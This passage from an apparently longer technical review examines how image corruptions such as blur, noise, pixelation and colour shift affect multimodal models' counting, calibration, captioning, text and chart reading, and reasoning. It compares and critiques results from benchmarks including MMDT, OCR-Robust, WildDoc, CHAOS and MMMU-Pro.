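| MM-Vet | Open questions that combine several abilities, including reading text | 61.2% | 52.0% | 9.2 points |
| MMBench | Many separate abilities | 80.0% | 72.5% | 7.5 points |
| MMVP | Differences between two similar-looking pictures | 77.0% | 71.3% | 5.7 points |
| MMStar | Reasoning that requires the picture | 65.9% | 60.7% | 5.2 points |
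| CV-Bench | Detection, counting and depth | 76.1% | 72.3% | 3.9 points |
| RealWorldQA | Driving and everyday scenes | 61.4% | 61.1% | 0.4 points |

RealWorldQA fits the expectation best. Hao and colleagues attribute its stability to questions that depend more on scene layout than on fine texture. The score rose to 63.4% at the mildest corruption level, a difference of about 15 questions out of 764.

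MMVP looks like a counterexample to the idea that fine detail fails first. It consists of images that CLIP, a widely used vision encoder, represents almost identically, though people can easily tell them apart. Hao and colleagues chose it because degradation tends to destroy the cues that distinguish such images, yet performance drops less on MMVP than on MMBench.

The result changes after correcting for guessing. MMVP uses yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get about half of them right. CLEAR-RL scored 27 points above that level on clean images and 21.3 points above it on the most heavily corrupted ones, so it kept 79% of its accuracy above chance. MMBench repeats each question with the answer options in a different order, which makes lucky guesses rare, and there the model kept about 91% of its accuracy. By this measure, performance fell considerably more on the fine differences tested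 in MMVP.

The table is a limited guide to other models because CLEAR-RL was specially trained to generate cleaner versions of corrupted images. At the strongest corruption level, it did so for 46.6% of MMVP images and 41.7% of RealWorldQA images, higher shares than on any other benchmark. An ordinary model doesn't do this and might lose more on both.

### Counting

Counting is hard for multimodal models even when the picture is clean. On ordinary images, the models in *GroundCount* (2026) averaged 69.8% on counting questions, compared with 84.8% for recognising objects and 78.2% for judging positions. Cluttered photographs are harder still. *CountQA* (Tamarapalli, Grover and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 1,500 questions about crowded real scenes, and the best model answered 42.9% correctly. The models' accuracy fell as the number of objects rose.

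Scores this low on clean images cannot fall much further under corruption, so judging whether counting is more or less fragile than other tasks requires both clean and corrupted scores.

*MMDT* (2025), a broad evaluation of trustworthiness and safety, includes a test that gives both. It reports accuracy on four abilities under zoom blur, Gaussian noise and pixelation, with what appear to be the scores on uncorrupted images in brackets. The results below average its figures over the three corruptions for two early open-weight models.

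| Ability | LLaVA: clean to corrupted | Drop | CogVLM: clean to corrupted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying objects | 79.2% to 59.2% | 20.0 points | 72.5% to 70.0% | 2.5 points |
| Counting | 22.5% to 17.5% | 5.0 points | 35.8% to 26.7% | 9.2 points |
| Spatial relations | 26.7% to 24.2% | 2.5 points | 55.0% to 53.3% | 1.7 points |
| Attributes | 69.2% to 55.8% | 13.3 points | 63.3% to 53.3% | 10.0 points |

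*MMDT* concludes that counting suffers the largest drops. That conclusion also covers other models and changes of artistic style, and it does not describe these two models well. LLaVA lost four times as many points on identification as on counting, and CogVLM lost slightly fewer points on counting than on attributes. The share of clean accuracy each model kept supports the conclusion for CogVLM, which kept 74% on counting, less than on any other ability. It does not for LLaVA, which kept 78% on counting and 75% on identification.

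The samples are small. Every published score is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be with 40 questions, so a single answer moves a score by 2.5 points. LLaVA's counting score rose by 2.5 points under pixelation. The only pattern common to both models is that scores for spatial relations fell least, which agrees with the DeepSeek-VL result under blur.

Refusals also make the results harder to interpret. GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model to accept images, often declined to answer when the distortion was severe, and *MMDT* reports 0% accuracy on counting as a result. This scoring treats a refusal as a wrong count, even though it is reasonable to decline to count objects in a severely distorted image.

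In a cleaner experiment, *BYO-Eval* (2025) generated chess scenes, blurred them at five levels and asked how many pieces were present. The prompt said that this was not a real game and that the number of pieces could vary arbitrarily, to discourage guesses based on how chess normally looks. Accuracy fell as blur increased, with a sharp decline at the highest level.

Results were mixed on whether blur does more harm when there are more pieces to count, which would be the best evidence that counting more objects requires more fine detail. At a fixed level of blur, GPT-4.1's error relative to the number of pieces stayed about the same or even shrank as the number grew. Llama-4-Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, did have more trouble with larger numbers under strong blur.

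GPT-4.1 also tended to count too many pieces as blur increased. *BYO-Eval* says this is expected because blur merges pixels and creates the illusion of extra objects. But merging could just as easily turn two neighbouring pieces into one and lower the count, so the explanation seems to have come after the result.

Other studies include counting but add little evidence. Hao and colleagues report a single score for CV-Bench, which mixes counting with other tasks. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) used 13 counting questions, so each answer changes accuracy by 7.7 percentage points. They chose the questions to study uncertainty and describe most of them as nearly impossible to count precisely. The straight lines they fitted to accuracy against severity explained between 2% and 61% of the variation, depending on the model and the corruption. With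 so few questions and such weak fits, the results can't show how fast counting deteriorates.

Models can also give a correct count without counting. *CounterCount* (2026) tests this with counterfactual images, in which a subject has an unusual number of some part. If a model recognises a three-legged bird as a bird and answers from general knowledge, it will say two. When the researchers blurred the background and the rest of the subject, leaving only the parts to be counted sharp, average accuracy across 16 models on multiple-choice questions rose by 4.3 points, and the bias towards the usual number fell by 4.8.

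In this case blur helped because it hid a misleading clue. This is a possible mechanism for the "visual quality paradox" described in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The blur differed from accidental damage, though, because an unsteady camera would blur the legs as well, and *CounterCount* chose the blur settings by trying several on one of the models.

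The same shortcut has the opposite effect on ordinary pictures. A model that recognises a blurred shape as a dog can say it has four legs without making out any of them, so a benchmark full of normal dogs, cars and hands would overstate how well models count in corrupted images. Tests with arbitrary numbers, such as the chess scenes, avoid much of this problem.

### Exact identity and stated confidence

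Open-ended answers can show a loss of detail that doesn't appear in a score. In an example from Borszukovszki and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, had to say where a photograph of Togetsukyo Bridge in Kyoto was taken. Claude named the bridge when the image was clean, but answered only "Kyoto, Japan" at the first three levels of defocus blur. At the fourth level it answered Lake Como in Italy, and at the fifth it said only that the place was a lake.

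The answers follow the expected order fairly closely. Claude lost the exact identity first, then the city, but kept some sense of a landscape with water to the end. In the fourth answer, it replaced the lost location with a specific but wrong one instead of becoming vaguer.

Claude's stated confidence also fell, but too slowly. It was between 75% and 90% for the correct answers, still 70% for Lake Como, and 60% for the last answer. In a second example, involving a much smaller detail, GPT-4V was asked what was on a sheep and correctly mentioned an ear tag, with 95% confidence. At the second level of noise, it replied that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence. It still treated the animal as a sheep, but did not indicate that the noise might have hidden a small object.

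Borszukovszki and colleagues chose these pictures as illustrations, so the broader results matter more. They tested GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro Vision with Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression at five levels. Besides the counting questions, they used 36 easy questions from a standard set and 29 deliberately difficult ones about scenes in Japan. They checked all the answers (more than 3,700) by hand because open questions can have several acceptable answers.

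To compare confidence with results, they used the expected calibration error. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sort the answers into groups by stated confidence.
2. In each group, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers.
3. Average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

An error of zero means that, for example, the answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

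On the easy questions, confidence exceeded accuracy for every model at every severity. As the images got worse, accuracy fell slightly while confidence stayed fairly stable, so the gap widened. This happened mostly under noise, and blur and compression had very little effect on the gap. On the difficult questions, calibration error rose clearly under all three corruptions, and severity explained at least 68% of the variation in that error for each combination of model and corruption.

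This pattern matches the results of Sui and colleagues, who used the probabilities of the answer options and found larger calibration errors under corruption in 13 models. The two methods are quite different, which makes the shared finding more credible. However, the three models in the hand-checked study are now old, and newer ones may state their confidence more accurately.

These results also depend on how each test treats refusals. Borszukovszki and colleagues left unanswered questions out of both accuracy and calibration, because declining to answer is the right response to an unreadable picture. GPT-4V refused far more often than the other two models under defocus blur, and it also had the lowest calibration error. Some of its advantage may come from skipping the hardest pictures. In *MMDT*, by contrast, refusals reduced GPT-4V's counting score to zero.

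### Is a surviving caption seen or guessed?

Captioning seems a natural test of coarse description, since the model has to say what the whole picture shows. Li and colleagues included captions in R-Bench alongside multiple-choice and open questions, and ran the models on both the reference images and their distorted versions. Hao and colleagues write that R-Bench lacks clean counterparts, which conflicts with that design. They also object that R-Bench combines different visual abilities in one score, which makes it hard to tell which ability failed.

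A smaller loss in captioning than in question answering is weak evidence that coarse perception is more robust, because a caption can leave out whatever the model can't make out. "People on a street" remains correct when corruption has hidden their number and faces, but a question about how many people there are requires a number. Captioning would probably lose less even if the model saw exactly the same things in both tasks.

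The consistency scores in MMCBench also favour the general scene over details such as number. Suppose the caption of the clean image describes two dogs running on a beach and the caption of the corrupted one describes three. The wrong number is likely to lower a measure of overall similarity only slightly because the captions are otherwise nearly the same, so a model can score high on consistency while failing completely to count.

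A finer analysis would split each caption into separate claims. *VisMoDAI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for BLIP-2, a 2023 image-captioning model. The tool parses each caption into objects, their relations and their attributes, and treats colour, number and size as separate kinds of attribute. It covers 16 corruptions at five levels, so a user can check whether the caption of a blurred image still mentions a dog but no longer says there are two. Counting remains hard to judge this way, because a caption may leave out the number even when the model could have counted the objects.

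Even when a caption is correct in every detail, the model may have relied more on guessing than on the picture. White patches on a green background are enough to suggest sheep in a field, and a language model can fill in the rest from what such scenes usually contain. On MMBench, the nine models in VLM-RobustBench answered about 41% of the questions correctly without an image.

Caption scores need a comparable baseline. One option would be to compare the caption of a corrupted picture with captions of other pictures of the same kind of scene. If it matches those as well as it matches the caption of the uncorrupted original, the model has recognized the type of scene but captured little about that particular picture. For example, a caption that mentioned only a stretch of water could pass a loose similarity test for both the blurred Kyoto photograph and a photograph of Lake Como.

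## How badly does text reading suffer, and are charts worse than documents?

A caption can be vague and still be correct, but a single wrong digit makes the answer to a question about a receipt's total wrong. Printed strokes are often only a few pixels wide, and some characters differ very little. For example, closing two small gaps turns a 3 into an 8. Blur that leaves a face recognisable can therefore make a number unreadable or make it look like a different one.

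Context helps a model read corrupted words but barely helps with numbers. A language model can fill in the missing letter in "rest_urant" because few English words fit, but the other digits in a phone number don't reveal a missing one.

Cheng and colleagues test reasoning over text separately because corruption causes discrete reading errors, which later steps then amplify. For example, if a model misreads 13.50 on a receipt as 18.50 and correctly adds 4.20, the total is still wrong by 5.00. The risk grows with the amount of text the model must read to answer a question. If errors are independent, a model that reads each figure correctly 99% of the time reads all 20 figures in a column correctly 82% of the time. At 95% per figure, that falls to 36%.

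These are reasons to expect text reading to suffer more than other tasks. The measurements are less clear.

### Scene text compared with objects

*Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions* makes the most direct comparison, though only for one model, the early open-weight LLaVA-1.5. It applies the 19 corruptions from ImageNet-C, at five severity levels, to two question sets. TextVQA-C has 5,000 questions about writing in photographs, such as the year on a calendar. GQA-C has 12,578 questions about objects and their attributes and positions.

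The table gives the model's accuracy at the highest severity for ten of the corruptions. Most of the figures are approximate.

| Corruption | Text questions | Drop | Object questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | – | 62.5% | – |
| Pixelation | 45% | 12.5 points | 45% | 17.5 points |
| Zoom blur | 45% | 12.5 points | just over 51% | 11 points |
| Elastic warping | 51.6% | 5.9 points | 49.3% | 13.2 points |
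| Lower contrast | 51.6% | 5.9 points | 52.7% | 9.8 points |
| Motion blur | 51–52% | 6 points | 53% | 9.5 points |
| Impulse noise | 53% | 4.5 points | 50% | 12.5 points |
| Gaussian noise | 53% | 4.5 points | below 50% | over 12.5 points |
| Frost | 53% | 4.5 points | 53% | 9.5 points |
| Speckle noise | 54% | 3.5 points | above 54% | under 8.5 points |
| Glass blur | 56% | 1.5 points | just under 50% | 13 points |

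The paper concludes that blur and snow harm text most, while frost and impulse noise harm objects most. Its results partly support the claim about text. Zoom blur and pixelation do the most harm, and accuracy under defocus blur is about 50%. The paper describes snow as the worst weather corruption for text but gives no accuracy for it. The results give little support to the claim about objects. Frost is one of the mildest corruptions in the table, and accuracy is lower under pixelation, elastic warping, glass blur and Gaussian noise than under impulse noise.

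The paper is also inconsistent about glass blur. In its detailed results, glass blur is the least harmful kind of blur for text, at 56%, but its summary lists it among the most damaging corruptions.

Object questions lost more points than text questions under nine of the ten corruptions, although the width of printed strokes would suggest the opposite. One possible reason is that LLaVA-1.5 could not read small print even in clean photographs, so the text questions it got right mostly concerned large lettering, which stays readable when corrupted. The clean score for objects may also exaggerate the difference, since several corruptions had already lowered object accuracy to 58% or 59% at their mildest setting. Between the mildest and strongest settings, lower contrast reduced text and object accuracy by nearly the same amount, 5.8 and 6.3 points respectively.

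### The questions and corruptions in OCR-Robust

Newer models read far better, and Cheng and colleagues tested 18 systems built on them. The name of their benchmark, OCR-Robust, refers to optical character recognition, the conversion of pictured text into characters. Its 812 questions require both reading and reasoning, and they fall into two groups:

- The document group has 482 questions on receipts, English and Chinese documents, advertisements, signs, infographics, screenshots, handwriting and mathematics problems.
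- The chart group has 330 questions: 150 on charts, 100 on tables and 80 on geometry diagrams.

The chart group reuses questions from existing datasets. For much of the document group, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions and answers, and people checked them. The tested systems must give only the answer. A program checks for an exact match, and if there is none, GPT-4o judges whether the answer means the same as the reference answer. Human reviewers agreed with 99% of the 367 judgements they checked.

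In the pilot study, the candidate corruptions reduced accuracy by between 2% (frost) and 46% (pixelation) relative to clean images. Cheng and colleagues also scored each corruption by how much results varied between models and how steadily accuracy fell as severity rose. They rejected pixelation and chose glass blur (45%), elastic warping (31%), motion blur (29%), colour shift (23%) and snow (22%).

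These percentages do not predict the main results well. Under the five chosen corruptions, models lost an average of 30% of their clean accuracy in the pilot, but only 6% in the document group and 9% in the chart group of the final benchmark. A different mix of models cannot explain this gap, because the five pilot models that appear in the main results kept 93% of their clean accuracy on documents and 88% on charts. The likely explanation is that the final severity settings have a milder effect than the pilot's, or that the pilot's 100 questions were unusually sensitive to corruption.

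### The gap between charts and documents

Retention in the worst of the 15 corrupted conditions averages 0.826 in the document group and 0.676 in the chart group. Averaging the 18 published values gives a slightly smaller gap, 0.828 versus 0.685.

Charts and documents differ mostly in this worst case. Average retention over all 15 conditions is 0.94 for documents and 0.91 for charts, and four of the 18 systems have higher average retention on charts. Cheng and colleagues write that worst-case retention is lower on charts for every model, but one system, a pipeline discussed below, is an exception.

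The gap between charts and documents is unlikely to be due to chance. All ten models with reported 95% intervals have lower worst-case retention on charts. For four of them, including Qwen3-VL-32B and Llama-4-Scout, the chart and document intervals do not overlap.

Colour shift is one of the main causes. At the strongest setting, several models lost more than 40% of their clean accuracy in the chart group. The corruption moves the red, green and blue channels of an image by 3, 4 or 5 pixels each in a random direction, like a badly aligned colour print, rather than replacing one hue with another. A black line two pixels wide can then split into three fainter lines in cyan, magenta and yellow, while a thick headline letter remains legible because its copies still overlap.

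Cheng and colleagues suggest that charts, tables and diagrams suffer more because they depend on fine visual cues. Thin axis lines and small labels fit that description, but so does the small print on a receipt. The two groups differ in several other ways that could produce the same gap:

- **Image size.** The channel offset has a fixed number of pixels, and the benchmark accepts images as small as 224 by 224. Five pixels are 2.2% of that width but only 0.25% of a scan 2,000 pixels wide. If the charts are smaller than the documents, colour shift would harm them more even if they were no harder to read.
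- **Generated pages.** The document group includes 100 mathematics problems on computer-generated images. A text-extraction program had to recover at least 90% of the characters before an image could enter the benchmark, so this material starts out unusually legible.
- **Questions that need no image.** GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of all the questions without seeing the picture. In the chart group, about half of these successes were geometry problems that state all their conditions in words. Corruption can hardly affect such questions, so charts and tables on their own may lose more than the group as a whole.

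The gap also depends on which corruptions were selected. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the selection on 1,000 resampled versions of the pilot, elastic warping qualified in 98% and colour shift in only 44%. A slightly different pilot could therefore have left out colour shift, the corruption that contributes most visibly to the gap.

Leaving out pixelation may have had the opposite effect and widened the gap between charts and documents, because pixelation makes a dense page of small print unreadable sooner than a few large chart labels. Rejecting it for making text unreadable is reasonable if people cannot read the characters either, but the benchmark's "worst case" then excludes the corruption that did the most harm in the pilot.

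### Two corruptions at once

A small follow-up experiment does include pixelation. Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the document questions with two corruptions applied together at medium severity, and compared the result with the effect of each corruption alone:

ratio = drop under both corruptions ÷ sum of the two separate drops

Pixelation and snow together lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, from 61.6% to 49.0%, while the drops from each alone add up to 6.6 points. The ratio of the combined drop to that sum is 1.91, where a ratio of 1 would mean that the losses add up.

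The published ratios imply that colour shift lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by about 4.6 points, snow by 3.9 and pixelation by 2.7, while glass blur and elastic warping did not lower it. The corruption that the pilot rejected as too destructive removed only about 4% of GPT-5.1's accuracy here. The pilot used different models and questions, but the result shows that a corruption's name is little help in predicting its effect.

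Snow and pixelation may combine badly because each removes information needed to compensate for the other. A reader can work out a letter partly covered by a snowflake from the strokes that are still visible, but pixelation averages those strokes into blocks and mixes in the white of the flake.

| Pair | Drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelation and snow | 12.7 points | 1.91 |
| Colour shift and snow | 9.2 points | 1.08 |
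| Colour shift and pixelation | 6.2 points | 0.86 |
| Elastic warping and snow | 5.8 points | 1.47 |
| Colour shift and elastic warping | 3.5 points | 0.77 |
| Glass blur and pixelation | 3.3 points | 1.23 |

Combining pixelation with snow loses about 29 more of the 482 questions than the sum of their separate losses. Most other pairs differ from the sum by two to five questions, and GPT-5.1's two runs on clean images differ by five, so ratios such as 0.86 or 1.23 are compatible with simple addition. The experiment covers one model at one severity, so it shows only that a combined loss can exceed the sum, and that tests of single corruptions can then underestimate the damage.

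### Photographs of printed pages

A photograph of a sheet of paper combines creases, shadows, slanted perspective and blur without software to simulate them. For *WildDoc*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) printed documents, charts and tables from three existing benchmarks and photographed each sheet four times under different conditions. They kept the original questions, so a model's answers can be compared between the clean file and the photographs. The collection has more than 12,000 photographs.

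The table averages the published scores of the 20 models in the study's first version, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL.

| Material | Original file | Photograph | Drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 81.3 | 55.5 | 26 points | 68% |
| Charts | 71.7 | 39.5 | 32 points | 55% |
| Tables | 61.1 | 39.9 | 21 points | 65% |

These losses are several times larger than those in OCR-Robust, although the models are also older. Charts again do worse than documents, this time under real photographic damage and not only in the worst case. But tables kept nearly as large a share of their score as documents did. Tables have as much structure as charts, so structure alone does not seem to make charts fragile. OCR-Robust's main results combine charts, tables and geometry diagrams, so this difference could not be seen there.

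Individual models vary widely. GPT-4o fell from 86.7 to 30.3 on charts but only from 91.5 to 63.2 on documents. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro lost 9.6 points on charts but 19.6 on documents. Six of the 20 models lost fewer points on charts than on documents.

Scoring differences make the comparison less certain. Document answers earn partial credit for the share of characters that match, as long as at least about half do. If the right answer is 1,250, a model that reads 1,260 still gets 0.8 of a point. Chart and table answers earn all or nothing, so the same misreading loses more credit there. Partial credit cannot explain why charts did worse than tables, since neither receives it.

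A second scoring problem affects charts in particular. The charts come from ChartQA, which usually accepts any number within 5% of the correct one, but Wang and colleagues define accuracy as an exact match. If the original charts were scored by the tolerant rule and the photographs by the strict one, part of the 32-point drop comes from the difference in scoring. Their description does not make clear whether this happened, but it is plausible given that GPT-4o dropped 56 points on charts and 21 on tables.

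People answered 1,000 document questions almost as accurately from the photographs (97.2%) as from the originals (98.1%), so the models failed on pages that people can read. OCR-Robust does not show that people can read its synthetically corrupted images. Wang and colleagues ran this check only on documents, not on charts.

Bent or wrinkled paper lowered scores more than changes in lighting did. Wrinkles, creases and bends lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score by 19 to 21 points and GPT-4o's by about 34. Changes in lighting lowered their scores by 13 and 26 points respectively, and photographing a screen instead of paper lowered them by only 8 and 9. This agrees with the large losses that Saxena and colleagues found under synthetic warping.

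Scores based on single photographs also overstate how reliably models read a page, because the answer can change from one photograph to the next. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 80.3 on photographed documents, but it answered only 63.1% of the questions correctly in all four photographs of the same page.

### What damages a chart

Charts also have a benchmark of their own, though without documents for comparison. Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CHAOS*, applied ten visual corruptions to the 2,500 questions of ChartQA and tested 13 models. They set the severity levels with the help of 42 people, who each started with a heavily damaged chart and moved to milder versions until they could answer a question about it:

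- At the easy level, at least 90% of the people could answer correctly.
- The middle level is the one at which people most often succeeded.
- The hard level is the most severe one at which at least one person succeeded.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 87.8% on clean charts and 85.5%, 75.2% and 49.9% at the three corruption levels. GPT-4o fell from 72.5% to 69.9%, 62.4% and 45.5%. Models shown a black image still answer roughly 10% to 15% of the questions correctly, so both models got useful information from the charts even at the hard level. The low scores at that level are of little use for comparing models with people, since nearly everyone in the study failed there too.

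GPT-4o's score on clean images is also 14 points lower than in the WildDoc comparison, although the model name and the source of the questions are the same. Differences in prompts and scoring rules evidently affect chart scores about as much as moderate corruption does.

Speckle, which scatters dark and light blobs over the image, generally did most harm, and fading did least. InternVL2, an open-weight model that scored 85.1% on clean charts, shows the range at the middle level:

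- Fading left 82.6%, and defocus blur 81.2%.
- Warping left 70.0%, and motion blur 62.2%.
- Shifting and rotating the chart, which can push parts of it out of the frame, left 47.1%.
- Speckle left 43.6%.

This order suggests that models need the printed labels and values more than the colours. Fading reduces a label's contrast but leaves its shape intact, while a blob can cover a digit completely. Moured and colleagues report that only 2% of ChartQA questions require accurate colour information, so the colour shift in OCR-Robust probably harms charts more by doubling their edges and letters than by altering the colours that link a line to its legend.

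Fading affected the people in the study very differently, and 75% could not answer the question about the faded chart. That question required following one coloured line among others. A benchmark with more such questions would probably make fading look much more harmful to models too.

Results by question type also suggest that reading is the weak point. Half of ChartQA consists of template questions, which mostly ask for a value printed on the chart. People wrote the other half, which more often needs arithmetic or comparison. Moured and colleagues conclude that template questions withstand corruption better. This holds for InternVL2 at the easy level of speckle, but at the hard level its score fell from 94.9% to 19.2% on the template questions and from 75.3% to 24.2% on the others. When a question asks only for a printed value, the model has nothing else to use once that value is illegible.

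Training on charts does not appear to protect a model. At the easy level, ChartLlama, which was trained specifically on charts, fell from 75.3% to 45.5%, while general models such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision lost less than four points. The average for chart specialists is less reliable because ChartAssistant's clean accuracy is 79.9% in the main results but averages 56.6% in the detailed results. Using the lower figure would shrink its drop at the easy level from 32 points to 8.

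### Extracting the text before answering

A specialised text-extraction model might help if reading is the weak point. Cheng and colleagues tested two pipelines in which PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 extracts the text and a second model answers from that text alone. The answering model was GPT-5.1 in the pipeline described earlier and Gemini 3 Flash in the other. They also ran both answering models on the images directly.

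| System | Documents, clean | Documents, worst-case retention | Charts, clean | Charts, worst-case retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with the image | 60.6% | 0.882 | 49.7% | 0.762 |
| GPT-5.1 with extracted text | 52.9% | 0.753 | 26.4% | 0.805 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the image | 79.1% | 0.932 | 69.7% | 0.870 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with extracted text | 65.2% | 0.796 | 48.8% | 0.665 |

Gemini ran in thinking mode in both of its rows. Extraction lowered accuracy in every case even before the images were corrupted, and by far more on charts than on documents. Plain text can record the labels of a bar chart but not the height of an unlabelled bar, and it loses most of a geometry diagram.

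Worst-case retention also fell in three of the four comparisons. A model that takes the image as input can use layout, word shapes and the question to resolve an unclear character. In the pipeline, the first stage has to resolve it without the question, and it passes a wrong digit to the second stage without marking it as uncertain.

GPT-5.1 was the only system that held up better on charts than on documents, with a worst-case retention rate of 0.805 on charts and 0.762 on documents. But it had very little accuracy to lose on charts. It answered about 21% of the chart questions correctly in its worst condition, compared with 38% when it saw the image.

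Both pipelines use the same extraction model, so a better one might change the result. However, evidence from real photographs supports this result. Wang and colleagues ran PaddleOCR, an extraction program from the same family, on 100 documents and found that the share of lines it read correctly was 20.2% lower in photographs. *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training* also reports that traditional pipelines depend on analyzing the page layout precisely and often fail on casually captured pages.

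Reading the page in a single step avoids that dependence but introduces other errors, including repeated text, invented text and inconsistent structure. *DocPTBench* (2025), which tests the transcription and translation of photographed documents, found substantial losses in both general multimodal models and specialised document readers. Translation quality on photographed pages fell by 12% on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference version.

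## Do reasoning tasks and thinking models suffer more?

Errors in reading an image carry over into later steps, so corruption might do more harm to models that reason at length before answering and to questions that need several steps of reasoning. Models that reason at length do often lose more points than the same models answering directly, but they usually remain more accurate. The main reasoning-heavy question set, however, loses fewer points than the perception-heavy one, largely because models can answer many of its questions without the picture.

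### MMBench and MMMU-Pro as task types

Saxena and colleagues use MMBench to represent visually grounded questions and MMMU-Pro to represent reasoning. The table shows averages across the nine models in their main comparison. They report the average visual gain (how much the image adds to a model's score), and the other rows are calculated from their figures for each model.

| Average of nine models | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
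|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.2% | 36.0% |
| Visual gain | 46.7 points | 11.9 points |
| Drop | 2.5 points | 1.1 points |
| Drop as a share of clean accuracy | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| Drop as a share of visual gain | 5.5% | 8.2% |

MMMU-Pro, the reasoning set, loses less than half as many accuracy points as MMBench and about the same share of clean accuracy. It loses more only as a share of visual gain, and this result is fragile. Only four of the nine models lose a larger share on MMMU-Pro, and one of them, Gemma 3 12B, loses 24.2%. Without Gemma, the average losses are 6.2% on MMMU-Pro and 5.3% on MMBench. For the on/off operations, such as flips and colour inversion, MMBench loses more, at 11.5% compared with 10.1% on MMMU-Pro.

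The subjects that lose most on MMMU-Pro are art (4.75 points), music (3.90), economics (3.69), art theory (3.46) and pharmacy (3.35). This ranking also gives little support to the idea that tasks requiring long reasoning suffer most, since mathematics and physics are not among the five and art questions presumably depend more on recognising what a picture shows than on long derivations. The ranking is rough, however, because each subject has at most 18 questions.

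Results from visual mathematics are similar. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) blurred, faded, cropped and rotated the images in multiple-choice questions from MathVista. On average, accuracy fell from 60.2% to 58.2% for GPT-4.1, from 69.6% to 68.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and from 71.9% to 69.4% for InternVL2.5-8B.

A set of chemistry exam questions is hard for these models even without corruption. Rehman and Shafique describe it as much more sensitive to corruption because accuracy on its corrupted images is often below 25%, but no model scored above 21.7% on the clean images either, and five of the seven scored higher after corruption. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on the clean images. They reject an implementation error as the explanation, although a fault in extracting the model's answers would produce the same score.

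### How guessing from the text hides visual failure

Qwen3-VL-8B scores 35.2% on MMMU-Pro with clean images and 23.8% without images. If a corruption made every image useless and the model did as well as it does from the text alone, its score would fall by only 11.4 points, leaving it with 68% of its clean accuracy.

The effect of image corruption is even harder to see in scores on the original MMMU, from which MMMU-Pro derives. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores 50.6% with the image and 41.3% without it, so the model could retain 82% of its score even if corruption made the images useless. Subtracting the chance level of 26.3% from both scores lowers retention to 62%, which is still high for a model given no image.

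Models can answer some exam questions without the image because the text already contains most of the needed information. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark covering many academic subjects, examined 60 questions that GPT-5 mini had answered correctly without the image. In some, the text stated the deciding conditions or the symbols needed for the calculation. In others, the model could rely on subject knowledge, eliminate options, or infer the answer from the form of the options or how such diagrams usually look.

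More capable models can guess well too. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from the 1,730 questions of the four-option version of MMMU-Pro. GPT-5.1 answered 48% correctly without images and 76% with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50% and 68%, and Gemini 3 Pro 45% and 81%. Random guessing would get 25% on this version and 10% on the ten-option version in VLM-RobustBench, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

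They then dropped every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without its image, which left 428. If the images of those questions were corrupted, lucky guesses would hide far fewer visual failures. However, many of the discarded questions may well require the image, because three models guessing independently at random would produce at least one correct answer on 58% of four-option questions.

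The wording of the prompt also affects the baseline. GPT-5.1 generally did worse when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess than when the image was left out without any mention. A model that receives a badly corrupted image gets no such warning, so the prompt that doesn't mention the missing image is the fairer comparison.

At the highest severity in VLM-RobustBench, 6.3% of all MMBench answers change from right to wrong, compared with 4.5% of MMMU-Pro answers. But models get far fewer MMMU-Pro questions right to begin with, so they lose about 12% of their correct answers on MMMU-Pro and about 7% on MMBench. Correct answers on MMMU-Pro are therefore less stable, though some were probably lucky guesses that any small change could reverse. Average accuracy partly hides this difference because changes from wrong to right offset well over half of the losses on MMMU-Pro,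 but only about a quarter of those on MMBench.

### A thinking model loses its lead on MMMU-Pro

Saxena and colleagues tested two Qwen3-VL models in three ways. In direct mode, the model had to reply with only a letter. In step-by-step mode, the same model was told to reason before answering. The third test used the thinking version, a separately trained model of the same size. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

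| Qwen3-VL-8B on MMMU-Pro | Direct | Step by step | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 35.2% | 42.0% | 50.0% |
| Average drop over 133 settings | 0.5 points | 3.1 points | 3.8 points |
| Average accuracy on corrupted images | 34.7% | 38.9% | 46.2% |
| Drop under the strongest upsampling | 8.9 points | – | 23.1 points |
| Accuracy under the strongest upsampling | 26.3% | – | 26.9% |

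The strongest upsampling removes almost all of the thinking version's 14.8-point advantage. Both models then score only a few points above the 23.8% that the direct version scores without an image. Among the smaller 4-billion-parameter models, the thinking version falls below the direct version at the middle setting, dropping from 43.5% to 24.4% while the direct version drops from 31.5% to 26.3%.

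This is an extreme case. Averaged over all corruptions, the larger thinking version still leads the direct version by 11.5 points, more than three quarters of its original lead.

Large losses are also more common among the thinking versions. Drops of more than ten points occur in 13.2% of their MMMU-Pro settings, compared with 1.3% for the direct Qwen models. The direct figure includes a third model, with 30 billion parameters, which accounts for all of those drops. But a fixed ten-point threshold favours the direct versions of the two smaller models, because their visual gains of only 7.1 and 11.4 points leave almost no room for a drop that large.

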